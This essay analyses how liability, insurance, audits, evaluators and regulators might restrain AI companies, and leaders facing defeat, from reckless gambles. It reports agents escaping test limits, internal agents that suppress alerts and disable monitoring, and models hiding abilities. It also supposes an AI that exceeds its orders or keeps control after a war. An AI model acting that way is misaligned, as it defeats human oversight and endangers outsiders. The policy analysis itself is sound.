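Weil wants companies to pay for the risks they take with other people's lives and property. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law doesn't fully achieve this because victims must prove negligence and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation. He would apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Courts already apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

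Strict liability alone cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster that the company risked. Suppose a careless decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $20 billion. A company with $200 billion could pay only a hundredth of the $20 trillion, so it bears $0.2 billion of the expected cost and everyone else bears the other $19.8 billion.

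Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a much smaller accident, which the company could afford to pay for. If a court added punitive damages of $99 billion after the smaller accident, the company's expected cost would rise by 0.2 × 99 = $19.8 billion. The company would then have to count the whole risk when deciding what to do, even though it could never pay for the disaster.

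The calculation works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the chance were 1 in 20, the punitive award would have to be $396 billion, about twice what the company owns, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, with the required cover increasing with a model's potentially dangerous abilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also suggests paying part of any punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

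A harder objection is that a company could prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. In the example, cutting the chance of a small accident from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100 would reduce the company's expected punitive damages from $19.8 billion to about $1 billion, but everyone else would lose the warning that an accident might have given. Similarly, an evergreening bank makes its loans look better in its reports without improving its borrowers' ability to repay.

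Weil concedes the danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the damages depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. The principle is right, but a court would need to estimate how a particular safety measure affects the probability of an event that has never occurred, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred.

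Researchers also disagree about how much to rely on courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He accepts that lawsuits after the event have limits and need other policies alongside them.

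Like double liability for bank owners, Weil's formula works best before a company is in financial trouble. An AI company that already expects to fail would lose little more by owing another $99 billion. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since no court has yet applied the formula to an AI developer.

### A lawsuit over the July attack

Governments can also sue before a catastrophe happens. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged that OpenAI's poorly supervised tests were a public nuisance and broke the state's law on unfair competition. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

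The penalties California requested show how small ordinary fines can be. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court could count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements to the public separately.

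Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These two requests could matter much more. Taking away the profit would reduce the reward for a successful gamble, which a fixed fine does not do. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

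### The missing insurance

Compulsory insurance could guarantee some money for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge more for dangerous behaviour, as the issuer of a surety bond might do with a bank. Insurers who cover AI errors often run simulated tests before selling a policy, which is already a kind of audit.

However, insurers will not sell AI companies enough insurance. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to possible investors in its share offering that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic had given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit.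 Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

The largest specialised policies cover only a small fraction of what a big AI developer can owe. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs a company that insures AI risks, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers it.

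Ordinary insurers have been removing AI from their coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The figure counts filings, so it does not show how many customers have lost cover.

Specialised insurance policies can leave out the risks a developer most needs covered. Some apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, so they might not cover an attack on another company by an agent that escapes from a test. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic acknowledges that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

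If a government made insurance compulsory now, it would have to either require only as much cover as insurers would sell or accept that developers could not legally release their most dangerous models. The second choice is defensible, because a risk that nobody will insure at any price may not be worth taking. But a legislature that did not intend to ban those models would probably lower the requirement.

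Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses instead. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls for government policy to help build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. A public guarantee could help do this but still encourage recklessness. If careful and careless developers paid the same premium, the guarantee would repeat the main mistake of American deposit insurance in the 1980s. A government would need to charge riskier companies more and inspect the companies it covered, and a model's chance of causing a disaster would be harder to price than a thrift's chance of failing.

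### Inspection by law

Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit should be good at finding weaknesses that last for months, such as tests that nobody carries out or monitoring results that nobody reads. It is less likely to catch a sudden change in behaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can test those models or appoint experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

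For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. That would deter a healthy company, but it might have less effect on one that thought it was about to lose its place in the market, which would expect either to win enough to afford the fine or to fail anyway. The power to withdraw a model should deter such a company more than a fine, because the company would lose the income it had hoped to gain by taking the risk.

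The EU's powers are weakest while a company is training a model or using it only internally. They mainly cover models on the EU market, and it is unclear how far the Commission could go to stop a training run. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released when OpenAI tested it, so a regulator that could act only on released models might have acted too late.

### The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

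In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

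Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Banks have the same problem with their accountants, but official bank examiners do not depend on the banks for business.

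OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They will be able to study some unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems, which outsiders rarely see. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

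The terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual assessors and choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

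The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most serious omission for preventing a gamble, because finding out whether a company is cutting corners under pressure requires comparing what it promised with what it did. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests that OpenAI applies to models late in training.

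The rules on publication could have been more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Evaluators had to bargain for such terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

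Employees may also hesitate to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, their colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

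Even an evaluator with full access would struggle to prove that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour in other settings. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They warned that those agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

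### What banks' internal controls can do

OpenAI's agents in July resembled a rogue trader more than a bank's owners, because they acted without permission and the company would have been better off if someone had stopped them. A developer therefore has its own reasons to adopt the controls that could have stopped Leeson or Kerviel. This is especially true when it works with an untrusted AI, meaning a system whose operator cannot verify that it will pursue the operator's aims.

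*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) shows how a developer could copy the arrangement most banks use. The researchers and product managers who build a model are the first line and must manage its risks. A separate risk or compliance team helps and challenges them. Internal auditors then check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors, so senior managers cannot easily suppress bad news.

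AI companies need to separate development from testing, because the people who develop a model often also test it for dangerous abilities. They want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to deceive anyone. Leeson's two jobs at Barings created a similar conflict. Someone outside the development team should choose some of the tests, keep them secret until they are needed and report the results.

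In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that internal auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, question staff and take confidential reports from employees. They could also check whether the company was obeying its own safety policy. Schuett thinks this check is especially important for promises to pause, because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

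That warning applies to Anthropic's old promise as much as to any new one. A company that pledges to pause if its safeguards are inadequate can comply on paper without ever pausing, as long as it always judges them adequate. An internal auditor could at least tell the board how the company reached that judgment.

There is little evidence about how well the three lines model works. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96 per cent of those at financial institutions said they had adopted it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, but it includes, for example, a survey of 37 German multinationals that measured how much managers thought risk had fallen rather than how much it had actually fallen.

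Critics also complain that dividing responsibility can leave nobody responsible, and that risk teams are often too close to the people they check or know too little to challenge them. The rogue trading cases at UBS and Société Générale support both complaints.

Schuett accepts that managers can capture an audit team and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions, such as how much technical information auditors should see, whether to hire them from outside and how often they should report. Good answers would make the audits harder to evade. But internal auditors work for the company, and an accurate report to the board will not stop directors who want to take a risk at outsiders' expense.

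### What could replace a capital ratio?

No single number can measure an AI company's condition the way a capital ratio measures a bank's, because the company's accounts show neither how far it has fallen behind its competitors nor how much harm its models could do. Regulators would have to combine several signs. The table's assessments are inferences from the bank cases and recent incidents.

| Possible trigger | Why it might work | How it could fail |
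|---|---|---|
| The company shortens or skips safety tests it had promised | It is a direct sign of cutting corners | The company can weaken the promise first |
| Its monitoring misses too many violations that outsiders have planted | It tests the safeguard without relying on the company's word | The company may prepare for familiar tests, or its models may recognise them |
| Its agents repeatedly break out of their limits | It counts real events | A company that looks harder will report more of them |
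| A model passes a set level in tests of dangerous abilities | It gives warning before release | The tests may miss an ability, or the model may hide it |
| The company is running out of cash or losing major customers | It is closest to a bank's distress | It comes late, and many struggling companies are not dangerous |

Planted violations are probably the best of these remedies. An outsider could secretly instruct an agent to break a rule and measure how often the company's monitoring catches it. METR has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's monitoring. If the share caught fell sharply as a company rushed towards a release, a regulator would have evidence that did not depend on the company's own assessment.

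Moving a company closer to punishment each time it reports an incident would be a mistake, because the company might start hiding incidents, as a trader hides his first loss when confessing would lose him his job. The public could then learn less, since most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's 80 losses of control came from OpenAI. It would be better to punish concealment heavily and treat prompt reports leniently.

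The monitoring records also have to be kept where the models can't alter them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such an agent can change the evidence against it, as Rusnak could with Allfirst's currency prices.

When a warning sign appears, the regulator should first impose limits that the company can recover from, such as barring it from starting a larger training run or from letting agents work without close supervision. Prompt corrective action similarly bars a weak bank from growing quickly. A false alarm would then delay the company by a few weeks, whereas an order to close might destroy a business that had done nothing wrong.

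### Who could order a halt?

The directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit may already have the power to stop a training run without new legislation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the nonprofit kept full control of safety and security decisions when OpenAI restructured, under commitments that state attorneys general had obtained. But the group also wants the directors to answer for how they handled the Hugging Face attack, and directors who approved a strategy may be slow to admit that it has become dangerous.

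A court can issue a binding order. California is asking for one, but the case may take years. The European Commission can act against models sold in the EU. No American official has a duty to halt a dangerous AI company the way bank supervisors have a duty to close a failing bank. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the White House accord contains no legal means of enforcement.

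A new AI regulator would need more than legal power, as the thrift insurer's lack of staff and money showed. The regulator would not have to repay depositors, but it would need engineers who understand training runs and officials willing to halt a project worth billions of dollars. Those officials would face the career incentives that Kane described, since halting a safe model would bring them immediate blame.

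### Ranking the remedies

To work on banks, a remedy needed a measure that was hard to fake, someone able and willing to act, and action before the gambler had nothing left to lose. This ranking applies those conditions to the remedies as they stood at the end of November 2026. The ranking is an inference, because none of the remedies has been tested on an AI company in serious distress.

| Remedy, best first | Hard to fake? | Can someone stop the company? | Early enough? |
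|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection backed by law | Partly, if inspectors run their own tests | Yes for models sold in the EU | Often, but less so before release |
| Internal audit and separate duties | Partly, because auditors can see a lot | Only if the board agrees | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, but companies limit their access | No | Yes, if they can publish quickly |
| Liability and insurance | Better after an accident than before one | Courts can, slowly | Only while the company has a lot to lose |
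| Voluntary pauses | No, because the company judges itself | Only the company | Sometimes |

Inspection backed by law ranks first, mainly because it comes with the power to take a model off the market. Internal audit ranks above embedded evaluators because auditors could see more and stay longer, but the order depends on the company. If a company's directors want to gamble, an outside evaluator who can publish a warning would be more useful than an auditor who can report only to them.

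Liability would move up the ranking if a legislature adopted strict liability and insurers offered much larger policies. Voluntary pauses have had the most visible effect so far, but they rank last because they depend on a company's managers wanting to be careful. A remedy for gambling has to work even when managers no longer want to be careful.

Giving a public inspector the access that Amodei and Altman promised to private inspectors would be the largest improvement available now. The Commission already has a legal power that METR and Apollo lack, but its authority is least certain before a model is released, when embedded evaluators can study it.

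## Can any of them restrain a government or armed faction that faces defeat?

Laws and audits can restrain an AI company because a government can enforce them. A government at war has no comparable authority above it, and an armed faction has usually stopped obeying its government. Political scientists have used the idea of gambling for resurrection to explain how such leaders behave when they are losing.

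### Why leaders prolong losing wars

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) modelled a leader who chooses whether to fight abroad and a public that chooses whether to keep him in office. The leader knows much more than the public about his chances of success, and he may be more aggressive or more timid than the public would like. The public cannot tell a foolish decision from a sensible one that went wrong, so it has to judge him by the result.

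If the public removes leaders who lose wars, leaders have a reason not to start reckless ones, though the public will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision. The threat of removal also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue. He will lose office if he makes peace but might still win if he fights on, and soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses if he fails. He may therefore prolong a war that a well-informed public would end.

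Prorok (2013) explains in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* that removal is a crude punishment, because the public can impose it only after a leader has failed and cannot vary it with the size of the failure. A leader who expects to be removed has little more to lose from a worse defeat, like a trader who has already hidden a large loss.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, object that a leader can have this motive even when he has no secrets. In their model everyone has the same information, and the leader stays in office if more than half of the people he depends on support him. Write x for the outcome of the war, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and n for the number of those people. If each supports him with probability x, his chance of staying in office is roughly

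Φ[√n(x − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With n = 200, the formula gives these results for a certain outcome and for an even bet with the same average:

| | Certain outcome | Chance of staying in office | Even bet | Chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.4 | 8% | 0.2 or 0.6 | 46% |
| Winning | 0.6 | 92% | 0.4 or 0.8 | 54% |

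Only the losing leader wants the bet. The public might do better by promising to spare a leader who accepts a modest defeat, but it would have no reason to keep that promise afterwards. If Goemans and Fey are right, better information alone will not stop the gamble.

### What losing leaders have done

One example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. German leaders no longer expected to win by ordinary means. They also feared that a peace without new territory or payments from the enemy would bring revolution, because they had refused to reward workers' sacrifices with political reform.

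On 19 December 1916 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". British leaders knew that Germany would refuse, and nine days later the cabinet learned that an unrestricted submarine campaign was likely. But they were confident of winning, and Goemans and Fey argue that they chose to let Germany gamble rather than offer terms its rulers could survive. Germany decided on the submarine campaign on 9 January, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States entered in April, and Germany lost the following year.

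Goemans and Fey chose this case to illustrate their model, so it cannot show how common such gambles are. Prorok's dissertation covers government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars from 1980 to 2010. It distinguishes leaders who were in power when the war began, or who had political or family ties to someone who was, from leaders who took over later without such ties.

Prorok (2015), in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, reported that leaders responsible for a civil war were 65 to 96 per cent more likely than other leaders to be punished for doing badly, whether by loss of power, exile, prison or death. They were also 69 per cent less likely to make concessions, and about four times as likely to end with either a major victory or total defeat. Sarah Croco's *Peace at What Price?* (2015) makes a similar argument about wars between states.

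Incentives may not explain the whole difference. A short, decisive war is more likely to end under the leader who started it, and people who start wars may believe more strongly in the cause. But some cases fit the theory well. In February 2001, senior members of the Burundian rebel group Palipehutu-FNL removed its founder, Kossan Kabura, after rumours that he was negotiating in secret. A successor who had not started the war later settled on similar terms and, according to Prorok, was not punished for it.

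### Betting on an untrusted AI

A losing government or faction could give an untrusted AI control of its weapons, or of decisions its generals and ministers normally make. Little research seems to have applied Downs and Rocke's reasoning to this choice directly, so the argument rests mainly on evidence from banks and wars.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A leader can settle now and lose everything he personally values, or hand his forces to an untrusted AI. Staying in power is worth 100 to him. The other columns show gains and losses to his country and to people outside the conflict, but not to the enemy.

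| | Probability | Leader | Country | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now | Certain | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| AI wins the war | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| War lost anyway | 0.7 | 0 | −60 | 0 |
| AI goes beyond its orders | 0.2 | 0 | −200 | −500 |
| Average with the AI | | 10 | −77 | −100 |

Using the AI is worth 10 to the leader, compared with 0 for not using it, but it raises the average combined loss to his country and the outsiders from 20 to 177.

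Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, model a related problem in which two states race to use a technology that could cause a disaster for both. A disaster costs each state 1 and losing the race costs it e, which measures how much the rivals dislike each other. Consider a simplified version, in which the rival is sure to win unless the weaker state acts now. If the technology succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability d, the weaker state uses it when

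d/s < e/(1 − e).

If e is 0.3, the state will use the technology only if success is more than twice as likely as disaster. If e is 0.9, the state will use it even when disaster is eight times as likely as success.

Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a shared disaster. That is reasonable for a country, but a leader who expects the winners to execute him may find losing as bad as disaster, and then any chance of success is enough to justify the risk. In the full model, a state far behind its rival is less likely to cut corners, because it has little chance of winning even if it does. So the greatest danger comes from a losing side with an AI good enough to change the outcome of the war.

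The model also implies that making the technology somewhat safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose e is 0.3, and s and d add up to 0.5. The weaker state won't use a technology with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but will use one with a 12 per cent chance, so the improvement raises the risk from zero to 12 per cent.

The Dead Hand is a partial precedent for giving a machine such power. Soviet leaders built it because they feared that an American strike on Moscow could stop them from retaliating. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, if the system lost contact with the Kremlin after someone had activated it in a crisis, it would check for signs of a nuclear explosion and then launch the remaining missiles.

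The Dead Hand was meant to discourage an attack. It was not a gamble for resurrection, because it could not have saved the Soviet leaders. An article in War on the Rocks sets out the argument that an automatic response gives an enemy less reason to test a country's resolve. This deterrent works only if the enemy knows what will trigger the response, and even the owner of an untrusted AI doesn't know what will trigger it.

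### Two differences from a bank's bet

The first difference is who bears the loss. A failed bank's unpaid losses fall mainly on its creditors and deposit insurer. An AI that attacks computer networks or controls powerful weapons could harm people in countries that are not part of the war and have no say in the decision to use it.

Unlike loans or land, the AI may also act on aims of its own. Even if it wins the war, it may not give control back. If it returned control only half the time, the leader in the example would expect 5 instead of 10, which is still better than settling. The AI might also press leaders to use it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, includes a fictional scenario in which an AI persuades American leaders that only it can stop a rival Chinese AI. They give it access to every defence system, and the two AIs then destroy most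 modern technology. A desperate leader would be easy to persuade, though the story is not evidence about real systems.

AI could also make leaders more careful. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher who studies wargames, says in The Insider that it may reduce the influence of fear, anger and fatigue in war. An AI that gave honest advice might tell a leader to settle. But the leader in the example would have no reason to listen, because he is not mistaken about his own interests.

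### Nobody can close a losing government

Closing a bank, setting its capital requirements and fining it all require a higher authority. Even if someone could fine a government at war, the fine would fall mostly on its people. The International Criminal Court can charge a leader with war crimes, but the threat of charges adds little to the fears of someone who already expects prison or death.

The enemy may be able to remove a leader who faces defeat, but the threat of removal can give him another reason to keep fighting. Prorok argues that governments and rebels often try to capture or kill an opposing leader because they don't trust him to keep a peace agreement.

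### Suppliers

Insolvent thrifts could gamble only while depositors supplied the money. A faction that relies on AI similarly needs chips, computing services and models, so the companies that provide them could refuse to support reckless use, as could governments that control exports.

In February 2026 Anthropic tried to set such a limit. According to The Trumpet's *The War Over AI Warfare*, it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end its contract, and other officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use a Cold War-era law against it. A supplier can therefore refuse, but its own government can penalise it heavily for doing so, even when that government is not losing a war.

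Foreign suppliers are harder to coerce than domestic ones, but easier to replace. When foreign lenders grew reluctant to fund Iceland's banks, the banks raised deposits from savers online. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China in 2022, and Stafford and colleagues note that a state-funded Chinese company began making its own advanced chips that year. Nobody can withdraw a model once a faction has copied it onto its own machines.

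Suppliers would have the most influence over a faction that rents its computing from abroad. They should set their conditions early, because a threat to cut off service gives a losing leader a reason to use the AI before the cutoff.

### Promises made in advance

Governments could agree never to give an AI certain powers, such as the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They would do best to agree before a war, when neither side knows which of them will be losing and need to gamble, just as a bank's owners must post a bond while the bank is still sound.

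A leader who expects to lose everything has little reason to keep a promise, and a rival's conduct can provide an excuse to break it earlier. Schneider fears that the American commitment to keep people in control of nuclear decisions could weaken as Russia and China add AI to their own command systems, Futurism reports. Anthropic faced much milder competition and still gave up part of its promise to pause.

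A government in a crisis can break a written pledge more easily than it can remove a physical obstacle. It could build its weapons so that they cannot accept orders from an AI, and let rivals inspect them. Rebuilding them would take time, which could give others a chance to intervene. But governments seldom let rivals look closely at their weapons, and inspectors could miss a change in software.

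### Shared control

A government can require several people to approve the use of an AI, just as a bank separates trading from settlement. One model is the permissive action link, a lock on some nuclear weapons that prevents anyone from using the weapon without a code. The person with the weapon needs the cooperation of whoever holds the code.

Leaders sometimes give up such control when they fear defeat. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command", but he wanted them to be able to respond if they lost contact with him.

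Shared control also fails if everyone who shares it expects to lose power in a defeat. The German politicians and generals who chose submarine warfare all belonged to a ruling class that feared revolution. The second person should therefore be someone who would not lose everything in a defeat. In the invented example, an officer who would keep a position worth 30 after a settlement would refuse to use the AI, even if she too would gain 100 from victory.

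Few leaders would willingly give such a person a veto. An ally that supplies weapons or money could insist that they do, but the ally's leaders may have staked their careers on the same war.

### Honest reporting of losses

Leaders can hide how badly a war is going. Prorok notes that each commander may know only his own front, while the leader receives all the reports and decides what to pass on. Independent inspectors could report directly to a legislature or, in a rebel group, to its senior commanders. They would resemble the finance staff at Société Générale whose separate copy of the data led to Kerviel being caught.

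Governments have a legitimate reason to keep their losses secret, because accurate reports would also help the enemy. They may also punish officers who bring bad news. The German leaders already knew they were losing, so telling them would not have changed their decision. The information has to reach people who can overrule or replace the leader and who have something to gain from peace.

Even then, Goemans and Fey's objection applies. A public that learns the truth may remove the leader at once, so he has a strong reason to hide it. He is more likely to report honestly if he can expect some leniency for admitting defeat early.

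### A defeat that leaders can survive

In the invented example, the leader would refuse to use the AI if a settlement were worth more than 10 to him. A settlement could be worth that much even if he lost power, for example if the winning side guaranteed his safety or another country offered him a home. Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on whether they stay in office and when losing office has less severe consequences.

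Prorok likewise suggests that mediators address the personal security of leaders responsible for the war as well as the political dispute, but expects peace to be most likely when leaders who weren't responsible take over. The Colombian government began talks with the FARC rebels in 2012, shortly after two such leaders had come to power. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that interstate wars that ended in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers, which suggests that a leader may also survive by letting someone else take the blame. These findings fit the argument, but they don't test whether promises of safety cause leaders to settle.

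Such promises have serious drawbacks. They can deny justice to the leader's victims. A leader who expects a comfortable exile may also start a war more readily, just as bank owners may take more risk if they expect a rescue. And he may not believe the promise, because the winners could break it once he has disarmed.

The winning side must also be willing to offer acceptable terms. In Goemans and Fey's model, it does so only if the outcome matters more to its own leader's survival than to the loser's. In 1916 the outcome mattered less to the survival of Britain's leaders than to that of Germany's, so Britain let Germany gamble. An untrusted AI could give the winners a stronger reason to settle, because they might suffer badly if the loser used it. But this would also give weak governments and factions a reason to acquire a dangerous AI and threaten to use it.

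The offer has to come before the leader hands control of his forces to an AI. After that, he may accept the terms but no longer be able to make those forces stop.
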